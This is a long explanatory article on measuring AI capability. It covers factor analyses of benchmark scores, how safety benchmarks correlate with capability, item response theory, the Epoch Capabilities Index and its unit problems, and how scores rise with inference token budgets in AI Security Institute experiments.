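Developers' priorities can also affect the scores. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one scale. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembled an average of the benchmark scores.

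The second component was only on the edge of statistical significance. Its largest positive weights were on tests in which a model acts as an agent: 0.42 for The Agent Company (simulated office work), 0.37 for OSUniverse and 0.35 for OSWorld (both about operating a computer), and 0.33 for an environment based on the factory-building game Factorio. Its largest negative weights were on two visual tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague of Burnham's recognised the pattern as Claude. The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

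*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern, using a model that gives each AI system a single capability number. Claude models did better than their numbers predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things.

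Burnham uses the second component to compare two explanations of the first. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on a single ability, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores. Burnham considers Claude's profile a bit of evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

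This is only slight evidence, since Burnham filled the many gaps in the table with values from the five most similar models, which could strengthen a pattern that related models share. The two worlds can also be mixed, with training having a strong general effect and some specialisation on top. A better test would use a task unlike anything in the models' training data and check whether scores on it still followed the general component. But Burnham points out that outsiders can't be sure which tasks qualify, because they don't know what the training data contained.

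### One ability or an average of many

Psychologists have argued about the equivalent question in humans for over a century. Krakauer distinguishes the claim that the first component of a set of test scores is large, which anyone can check, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. People often confuse the two, but the first can be true without the second. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities. If each test draws at random on 60 of 100 independent abilities, two tests will share 36 on average and correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6.

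This is a question of *construct validity*, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The ADeLe Team, whose evaluation method rates how much each task demands of 18 predefined capabilities, argued in 2026 that factor analysis can't settle this question for AI because it needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, and AI has neither. If all current models have a capability, or none do, it won't produce differences in their scores, so no factor for it will appear. For example, nearly every benchmark requires reading English, but that ability no longer separates leading models. The team also objects that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

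These are good reasons not to treat a factor as a permanent part of how AI works. They don't undermine the finding that today's models differ mainly along one dimension, because that finding only describes differences between those models. Choosing 18 capabilities in advance doesn't remove the correlation either, since a model's levels on all 18 may still rise together. But it does let researchers check directly what benchmarks test. For 9 of the 14 benchmarks that the ADeLe Team examined, none of the capabilities the designers claimed to measure matched those the tasks actually measured.

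Hardy and colleagues come closest to defending a real general factor. They used *confirmatory factor analysis*, in which researchers specify several structures beforehand and test which fits best. They preferred a *bifactor* structure, in which each question depends on a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark. It predicted held-out answers with an accuracy of 0.95, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. A general factor alone reached 0.90, so the benchmark-specific factors added fairly little. Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, also reached 0.95 but could not explain the correlations between benchmarks.

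Kearns reached a less favourable conclusion from the same leaderboard. A standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then built a model with a separate term for size. This model produced two main factors of similar importance, which explained 41% and 36%, and Kearns concluded that the general factor had been an illusion. However, the model also rescaled the scores to allow for their flattening near the top and bottom. Kearns fitted another version with the rescaling but no size term, and its two main factors explained 41% and 37%. The rescaling therefore seems to have split the factor, with little contribution from the size term.

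Both analyses link the general factor to model size, so the disagreement is largely about what that link means. Kearns interprets the factor as a proxy for size, which is a design choice, while Hardy and colleagues interpret it as a real general ability that grows with scale. We would see the same correlation in either case, so more leaderboard data of this kind won't show which interpretation is right.

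Krakauer also found a strong general factor, but argues that specialised abilities are developing beneath it. After removing the first component from five benchmarks, Krakauer found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This pattern is mostly a result of arithmetic rather than a trade-off between skills. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights on the first component, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so the average correlation has to be close to −1/4. The two clearly positive correlations (0.59 and 0.53) are more informative, because they fall within the two groups of tests that Krakauer's second component separated.

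Whatever the general factor is, its practical value depends on how well it predicts performance outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, and the six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capability index. A model can therefore lead on a general scale and still be unable to do a particular job, although the scale may still rank the models correctly.

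### Safety benchmarks and capability

Safety benchmarks ought to add something new to a table of capability scores, since a more capable model isn't necessarily a safer one. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do in *Safetywashing*. They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, then correlated it with results on safety tests. They also correlated the safety results with training compute for the 21 models whose compute they could estimate. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average. On all the tests below, a higher score means safer behaviour.

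| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |

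The first three tests largely measured capability. A developer could raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They count the last two tests as having low correlations because greater capability doesn't improve the scores. But −0.67 is a strong correlation. The more capable models in this sample tended to be more sycophantic, and capability predicted their sycophancy scores about as well as one capability benchmark predicts another.

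The scoring rule can determine whether a test's scores rise with accuracy. Ren's team measured *calibration*, whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, in two ways on the same exam questions. The Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

More recent work shows that safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and analysed the 134 with complete results. A one-factor model explained 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly. A three-factor model explained 77%, and the researchers named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01).

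Benchmarks within the same factor still overlapped a lot. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging the three scores would count strictness twice and then partly cancel it out. A model that refused every request would average about 67% and one that refused none about 33%, although neither can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

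Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmarks, so their three factors could differ from each other and still overlap with capability. Truthfulness is the most likely to overlap, because TruthfulQA helps define it and correlated at 0.81 with capability in the 2024 sample. Refusal strictness is more likely to be separate, since developers can make a model stricter or more lenient without making it more capable. Running both kinds of benchmark on the same current models would show whether the factors overlap with capability.

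### The case for redundant benchmarks

Overlap between benchmarks can be useful because any one benchmark may have faulty or leaked tasks. Kearns argues that relying on a single mathematics benchmark would be a problem, but that many separate measurements can give a good estimate even when each has faults. If the errors in four benchmarks are independent and each has a standard deviation of 6 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 3 points.

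Averaging works less well when the benchmarks share a fault. If their errors correlate at 0.25, perhaps because they all use multiple-choice questions, averaging four benchmarks reduces the error only to about 4 points, and adding more can't reduce it below 3. Redundant tests are therefore more useful when they measure the same skill with different formats, authors and sources of questions.

Overlap between benchmarks can also help expose a contaminated test. If a model ranks mid-field on three mathematics benchmarks and first on a fourth, the fourth should be checked for leaked questions. The high score alone can't prove a leak, because real specialisation could produce the same result. Claude's better-than-predicted results on SWE-bench Verified, for example, could in principle come from either. New coding tasks, written after the model finished training, would help to separate the two.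 A model that is good at coding should also do well on them, while one that had memorised the old answers should drop to the level its other scores predict.

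## Combining benchmarks into one capability scale

To check a coding score against a model's other scores, an analyst has to predict it from them. A plain average is a poor guide because developers run different models on different benchmarks, and some benchmarks are much harder than others, so a model that took only easy tests will have a high average. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem in four domains and found that simple averages produce misleading rankings when many results are missing and the tests differ widely in difficulty. Kang's remedy is *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together. It was first used in education, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

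### Ability, difficulty and slope

The simplest version is the one-parameter or *Rasch* model, which US government evaluators also use. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

This is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is 1 unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at 2 units it is 88%. Turning the formula around converts a success rate p into a distance on the scale:

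θ − β = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and its unit is the *logit*.

Nobody can observe a model's ability or a question's difficulty directly, so the analyst starts with guesses and corrects them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a textbook chapter, shows that the correction depends on the gap between actual and predicted results. If a model answers 12 questions correctly but the current guesses predicted 10, the analyst raises its estimated ability. If fewer models than predicted solve a question, the analyst raises its estimated difficulty. The analyst repeats this until the gaps are as small as possible.

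The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. The analyst has to choose it, for example by making the difficulties average zero. If a model answers everything correctly, its best-fitting ability is infinite. Analysts usually handle this with a *prior*, an assumption about which values are plausible, which pulls extreme estimates towards the middle.

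The two-parameter model adds a slope a to each question, so the exponent becomes −a(θ − β). The slope determines how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model 1 unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of success with a slope of 2, compared with 73% with a slope of 1. Slopes also affect how much each correct answer counts. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on questions with different slopes.

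### Linking models through a shared test

The same formulas work for whole benchmarks if the average score replaces the success rate. In this invented example, all the slopes are 1 and a dash marks a test that nobody ran.

| | Old test | Shared test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 88% | 50% | – |
| Model Y | – | 88% | 50% |
| Model Z | – | – | 27% |

If the shared test's difficulty is set at 0, Model X's score of 50% on it gives X an ability of 0, and Model Y's 88% gives Y an ability of 2. Y scored 50% on the new test, so that test has a difficulty of 2. X scored 88% on the old test, so that test has a difficulty of −2.

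X and Y have the same plain average, 69%, although Y is 2 units more capable. Model Z can be placed on the scale even though it took none of the tests X took. Its 27% on the new test puts its capability at 1, which is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, so it is more capable than X despite having the lowest average in the table. The scale also predicts that X would score about 12% on the new test and Z about 73% on the shared one.

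These conclusions depend on a few linked estimates, so one error can change them. If answers to the shared test had leaked into Y's training data, and Y would otherwise have scored 73%, then Y's ability and the new test's difficulty would both be 1, and Z's ability would drop to 0, level with X. A wrong slope can also distort the results. If the new test's slope were 2, Z's score of 27% would put its ability at 1.5 instead of 1.

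In practice, scales therefore need many links. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts the price of AI services for quality, links older and newer models only through benchmarks with at least ten scores on each side of July 2024. The newer models' scores must also have a standard deviation of at least 10 points. Even so, the standard errors for its 782 models range from 0.033 to 3.337, so some models' positions on the scale are about a hundred times more precise than others.

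### How many models the estimates need

AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, whereas a human exam may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions. The models' abilities may also fall into clusters instead of following a bell curve. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how these differences affect IRT estimates. They took question characteristics and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated artificial tables of right and wrong answers under three common IRT models, so they knew the true values. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 simulated conditions.

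Classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. Faster methods handled these, but their rankings and their estimates for individual questions could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Much of the trouble in published work comes from estimating slopes. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tried a two-parameter fit with 15 models. The fit did not converge, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. On a question with a slope of 1, that 27-logit gap would give the strongest model more than 500 billion times the weakest model's odds of answering correctly, a difference that 15 models' answers could hardly establish. The one-parameter version converged and kept the models in their original order. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) compared the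 two versions on 25 benchmarks with 12 models. A standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the one-parameter version on 21 benchmarks, and the two-parameter fits for the other four showed signs of failure.

In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions made estimates of models' ability more accurate. It did little to improve estimates of the questions' difficulties and slopes, because each question still had answers from the same number of models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used far more data, with 1,000 models and 14,042 questions. But its models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has many near-duplicates, so the effective number of models is smaller.

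Small differences between near-perfect scores can also become large differences on the ability scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted a two-parameter model to a safety benchmark on which 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The paper interprets this spread as extra resolution among the safest models, which may be partly right. However, with a slope of 1, going from 99% to 99.9% raises estimated ability as much as going from 50% to 91%. On a 1,000-question test, going from 99% to 99.9% takes only nine more correct answers, and a few faulty questions could produce or erase that gain.

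### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It treats each benchmark as a single question with a score between 0 and 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α_b is its slope. Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

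| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch adjusts the scores before fitting the formula. If random guessing would earn 25%, a score of 25% becomes zero. If a benchmark has a known share of faulty tasks, Epoch rescales it so that the best achievable score is 100%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the tasks in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 were faulty, so a raw score of 40% would become 40/57, or about 70%.

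The fit uses only the scores that exist. It links models that share few tests, such as X and Z in the invented table, through other models and benchmarks. To get an ECI, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling, because scores near either end provide little information about its position.

Epoch uses Bayesian statistics to estimate all three parameters together, which produces a range of plausible values instead of a single best fit. The published ECI is the average of that range, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right. Epoch lets each benchmark have its own noise level, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. If a benchmark's scores typically miss the prediction by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they should miss by 6 points at 90% and by 2 at 99%.

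These intervals may be too narrow. The formula treats errors on different benchmarks as independent, so it counts overlapping tests as more evidence than they provide.

In the last step, Epoch shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Those two models have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Zero has no special meaning, and the scale has no maximum.

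### Reading the index

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. With the slopes and difficulty above, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, while one at 169 should score about 87% and 99.3%. The gap of about 4 points on WeirdML is just about enough to distinguish the two models, but the gap of about 0.5 points on ARC-AGI is too small.

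The index is best at comparing models across years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, should score only 4% on ARC-AGI. That score and Fable 5.2's 99.8% are so close to the ends of the scale that they give little idea of how far apart the two models are. The index estimates that gap using results from easier and harder benchmarks and from models released in between.

The highest score has risen quickly in recent months. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported a record 161 for Claude Fable 5, a rise of 13 points in about five months, while the 20 points between the two anchor models took about 14 months. Some of the recent rise may come from recalculating scores, though. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its later value.

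Epoch AI fits all the data jointly, so a model's value can change when other models get new scores. Values above 150 are especially sensitive to this because both anchors are at or below 150. If new data brought the estimates for the two anchors 10% closer together on the raw scale, a model at 170 would move to about 172, even if its raw distance from GPT-5 stayed the same.

Epoch says that only the differences between values are meaningful. It treats the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It takes a steeper trend as a sign of faster progress. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, found that capability rose roughly linearly over time, even though their statistical model was given no dates. They suggest watching for departures from that line, which might appear if AI begins to speed up AI research.

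### What one number hides

GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall value in Lee's analysis, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. Its overall lead concealed a weakness in software engineering, where it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch puts these subject scores on the general scale, so a mathematics score of 170 means the model does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall ECI of 170. A highly specialised model can excel at its speciality despite a low overall value.

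The formula also has no term for the testing budget. Model C in the first section's invented table scored 35% on a cybersecurity benchmark with 100,000 tokens per task and 70% with 10 million. If the benchmark had WeirdML's slope, those two scores would imply capabilities 18 ECI points apart for the same model. Including other benchmarks would narrow this gap, unless the testers used a small budget on those too.

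The choice of benchmarks determines what "general capability" means. Epoch leaves out tests that rate models only against each other, such as WebDev Arena, because their results don't fit between 0 and 1. Benchmarks whose scores rise more steeply with capability also count for more, though nobody chose this weighting to reflect how useful the tasks are. Influence grows with the square of the slope, so ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence as WeirdML on the value of a model near their shared difficulty, if both benchmarks were equally noisy.

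Epoch acknowledges that developers may publish flattering results or train their models for particular benchmarks. It reduces the first problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Training for benchmarks is harder to correct for, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of openly available models do it more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the leading closed ones.

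### The objection about units

Saying that progress has sped up, or that one lead is twice as large as another, requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no current measure of AI has this property. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the formula the analyst chose.

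The one-parameter model makes this easy to see. Replace ability θ with strength A = e^θ, and difficulty β with B = e^β. The formula becomes

P(correct) = A / (A + B),

and every prediction stays exactly the same. Three successive models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 show steady progress. Their strengths are 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which looks like rapid acceleration. No test result could show which description is right, because both predict the same results.

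The same thing can happen with the ECI. Epoch noted that when it launched the index, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete. If that relationship had held throughout, going from 130 to 150 would have multiplied the time horizon by 16, and going from 150 to 174 would have multiplied it by about 28. The second gain is 1.2 times the first on the index, but it would be about 29 times the first when measured in hours.

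The logistic curve is an assumption, and other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores about as well while spacing the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem. ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so another reasonable curve would give broadly similar results.

A more serious problem is that benchmarks change along with the models, because designers build new tests to separate the models of the day. If newer tests cover a narrower range of ability, the same real improvement will produce a larger jump in scores. The slope parameter can correct for this, but only if every benchmark follows a logistic curve and the curves differ only in position and steepness. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the reasoning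 models that appeared around the same time. Lewis suspects this explains at least part of the ECI's apparent acceleration in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had looked for the acceleration in other data by building separate indexes and rescaling them to the same 130 and 150 anchors. By Lewis's account, the acceleration also appeared in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis thinks that the first two have the same flaw as the ECI, because their later and harder tasks are also steeper, and that WeirdML does not have it because it is a single test with a gentler slope. A real acceleration that was strongest in reasoning would also fit these results, and Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive.

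Neither stricter nor looser statistical assumptions would let the scale show how much better one model is than another. If all benchmarks had the same slope, each unit of ability would multiply the odds of passing a benchmark task by the same factor, but passing twice as many mathematics questions doesn't make a model twice as good at mathematics. If the curve isn't assumed to have a particular shape, the scale only ranks the models.

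### Orderings and outside anchors

The order of models, at least, is fairly robust. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with a capability measure built from a different set of benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions. *Messier* (2026) fitted a one-parameter model to results on individual tasks and also found an order similar to Epoch's.

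This agreement is less surprising because benchmarks overlap so much that almost any broad average will rank models similarly. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, built its own index, which ranked AI agents almost exactly as their plain pass rates did. All the agents faced the same tasks, so the index had little to correct. A joint scale improves a ranking mainly when models have taken different tests.

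Conclusions about the size of a capability gap need more care than conclusions about its direction. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used the ECI to audit how far the models in academic papers trail the best available ones. The gap had the same direction when the audit used Chatbot Arena ratings or Artificial Analysis's index. But there is no fixed conversion between the scales, so the audit matched percentiles to translate a cutoff of 12 points on the ECI into 94.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.0 on Artificial Analysis's index.

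Analysts can give a scale a meaningful unit by tying ability to something outside the tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points to the Lexile Framework, which did this for reading, and to time horizons, which tie AI ability to human working time. The paper notes that the ECI can combine many more benchmarks because it has no such anchor, but is harder to interpret. Users of an anchored scale must also decide which outside quantity matters, and that decision can reverse a conclusion.

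*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of metric affects the gap between expensive and cheap models. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two developers who both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. One increases its training spending exponentially, while the other keeps its budget fixed. On any measure with a ceiling, such as accuracy, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the same maximum. They call these metrics "meek", as in the meek inheriting the earth, and use "mighty" for metrics on which a gap remains.

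Reliability is closely related to accuracy, and engineers often count it in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts the error rate by a factor of ten. In this invented example, the developer that spends more gains two nines per period and the other gains one.

| Period | Big spender's error rate | Fixed budget's error rate | Gap in accuracy | Gap in nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
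| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.99 points | 2 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 3 |

Both columns describe the same models, but the accuracy gap almost disappears while the gap in nines triples. Fogelson and colleagues derive this pattern from the usual finding that error falls as a power of training compute. At typical rates, each halving of the error takes about 90 times as much compute, so the number of nines rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

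Like a count of the nines in a model's accuracy (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three), the ECI has no ceiling. Its underlying capability scale rises roughly with the logarithm of compute. A cheap model could therefore catch up with an expensive one on every existing benchmark and still fall further behind on the index. In practice, developers would need new, harder benchmarks to measure that gap, because faulty questions and chance make the third or fourth nine on an old benchmark almost impossible to measure.

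The derivation assumes that errors at each step are independent and that spending keeps growing exponentially. It also describes the long run, and a gap that eventually closes may widen for years first. Within those limits, the right scale depends on how people will use the model. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants that work to be correct, so the advantage of expensive models will shrink over time. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and will keep benefiting from more compute.

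Governments face the same choice when they restrict exports of advanced chips. If a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, export controls can only delay a rival whose hardware and algorithms keep improving. If the danger keeps growing with capability, the controls could preserve a lasting lead over that rival.

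## How scores change with inference compute

A capability index leaves out the testing budget, so it can't show what a model could do with more tokens. To find out, evaluators have to let the model keep working and record when each success occurs. McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this on seven benchmarks and published the results in June 2026.

### From single runs to a curve

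A *run* is one attempt at a task, from the opening prompt until the model stops or the tester stops it. Run i gets a final score s_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, or the best partial mark on a benchmark that awards partial credit. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The run counts as zero before that point and as s_i afterwards:

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 if t < κ_i.

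The capability curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S_1(t) + S_2(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

Suppose a model attempts a pass/fail task three times, with a cap of 10 million tokens per run. The first run succeeds after 200,000 tokens and the second after 4 million. The third reaches the cap without a correct answer. The success rate is 0% for budgets below 200,000 tokens, 33% from there to 4 million, and 67% from 4 million to the cap. A tester who had allowed only a million tokens per run would have reported 33%. One set of long runs therefore gives the score at every smaller budget too, as long as the model doesn't pace itself according to the limit.

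Statisticians call the third run a *censored observation*. Ten million tokens were not enough for it to succeed, but it might have succeeded at 11 million or never. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only the minimum time those patients survived. A table of scores lists the third run as a zero. If many runs end this way, the score at the cap is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with a larger budget.

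Models can also fail without running out of tokens. If a model stops after 300,000 tokens with budget left, a larger budget wouldn't have changed its score.

### The experiment

The main experiment tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) on five benchmarks. McFadyen's team added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, one covering ten models and the other five. In all, the results covered 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

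| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Problems from real software projects | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many academic fields | 100 | 5 million |
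| Cyber CTFs | Security puzzles with a hidden text to find | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | One long attack on a simulated network | 1 | 100 million |

A large cap helps only if the model can keep track of a long run, and models can take in only a limited amount of text at once (the context window). The researchers therefore used *context compaction*. Whenever the text in use passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model.

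They also let each model submit up to 999 answers per run. After each answer, they prompted it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback and five without. In the runs with feedback, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct (or how many points it had earned, on HealthBench), and the run ended at the first fully correct one. A separate AI model stopped any run in which three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. The cybersecurity results came from a similar set-up, with feedback in every run.

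### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared their scores at the cap with those at the budgets other testers typically use. Some publishers limit time or turns instead of tokens, so the team estimated how many tokens its own runs had used by the same point. The last column below gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the rows easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (upper end) | Average gain at the cap | Gain per tenfold increase |
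|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

TerminalBench looks nearly flat in the third column, and McFadyen's team groups it with SWE-Bench Pro as having little room for improvement, but its budget rose by only 37%. Its scores were climbing at a rate between those of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, although such a small budget increase makes the rate hard to estimate. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median task gets 15 minutes, so many published TerminalBench scores probably come from runs that used far fewer tokens. AISI's companion article, *More compute, more capability*,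 reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

The two largest gains, on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, are also the least certain. McFadyen and colleagues report margins of error of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points respectively, almost as large as the gains. FrontierMath had just 12 tasks, and newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

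### Testing for a plateau

To decide whether a curve had flattened, McFadyen's team measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀(2).

Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.30, this converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. The researchers counted a curve as flat if g was below 1 point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

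The test for a flat curve is strict. With 100 tasks and five runs each, one extra success adds 0.2 points and two add 0.4, so a curve counts as flat only if at most one of the 500 runs succeeded in the second half of the budget. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs per condition, a single late success makes a curve count as rising. A curve that fails the test may still be close to its limit, as McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge for two OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro.

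On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the cap, as were all ten on the Cyber CTFs. On HealthBench, all six models' scores flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores flattened early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's score flattened before the typical budget, but without feedback, five of the six flattened before the cap.

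On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models' scores leveled off as inference compute increased, while the scores of the three models in between kept rising. McFadyen's team suggests that the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably lacked the ability to get further, while the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026, had already completed most of the task.

Evaluators don't need a full curve for every benchmark. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, points out that a raw score at a reasonable budget is enough when extra spending barely changes the score. HealthBench meets that condition under this protocol. But evaluators have to measure a curve at least once to know that it is flat, and check again when new models appear.

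### Equal gains from each doubling

AISI's earliest evidence for this kind of scaling came from cybersecurity. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular ran models with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular, which limited turns instead of tokens, also found continued gains, especially for newer models.

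When a score rises by a constant amount with each doubling of the token budget, each gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so each adds between 5 and 6 points. The first doubling takes only 2 million extra tokens per run, but gaining another 5 or 6 points beyond 30% would take an extra 50 million.

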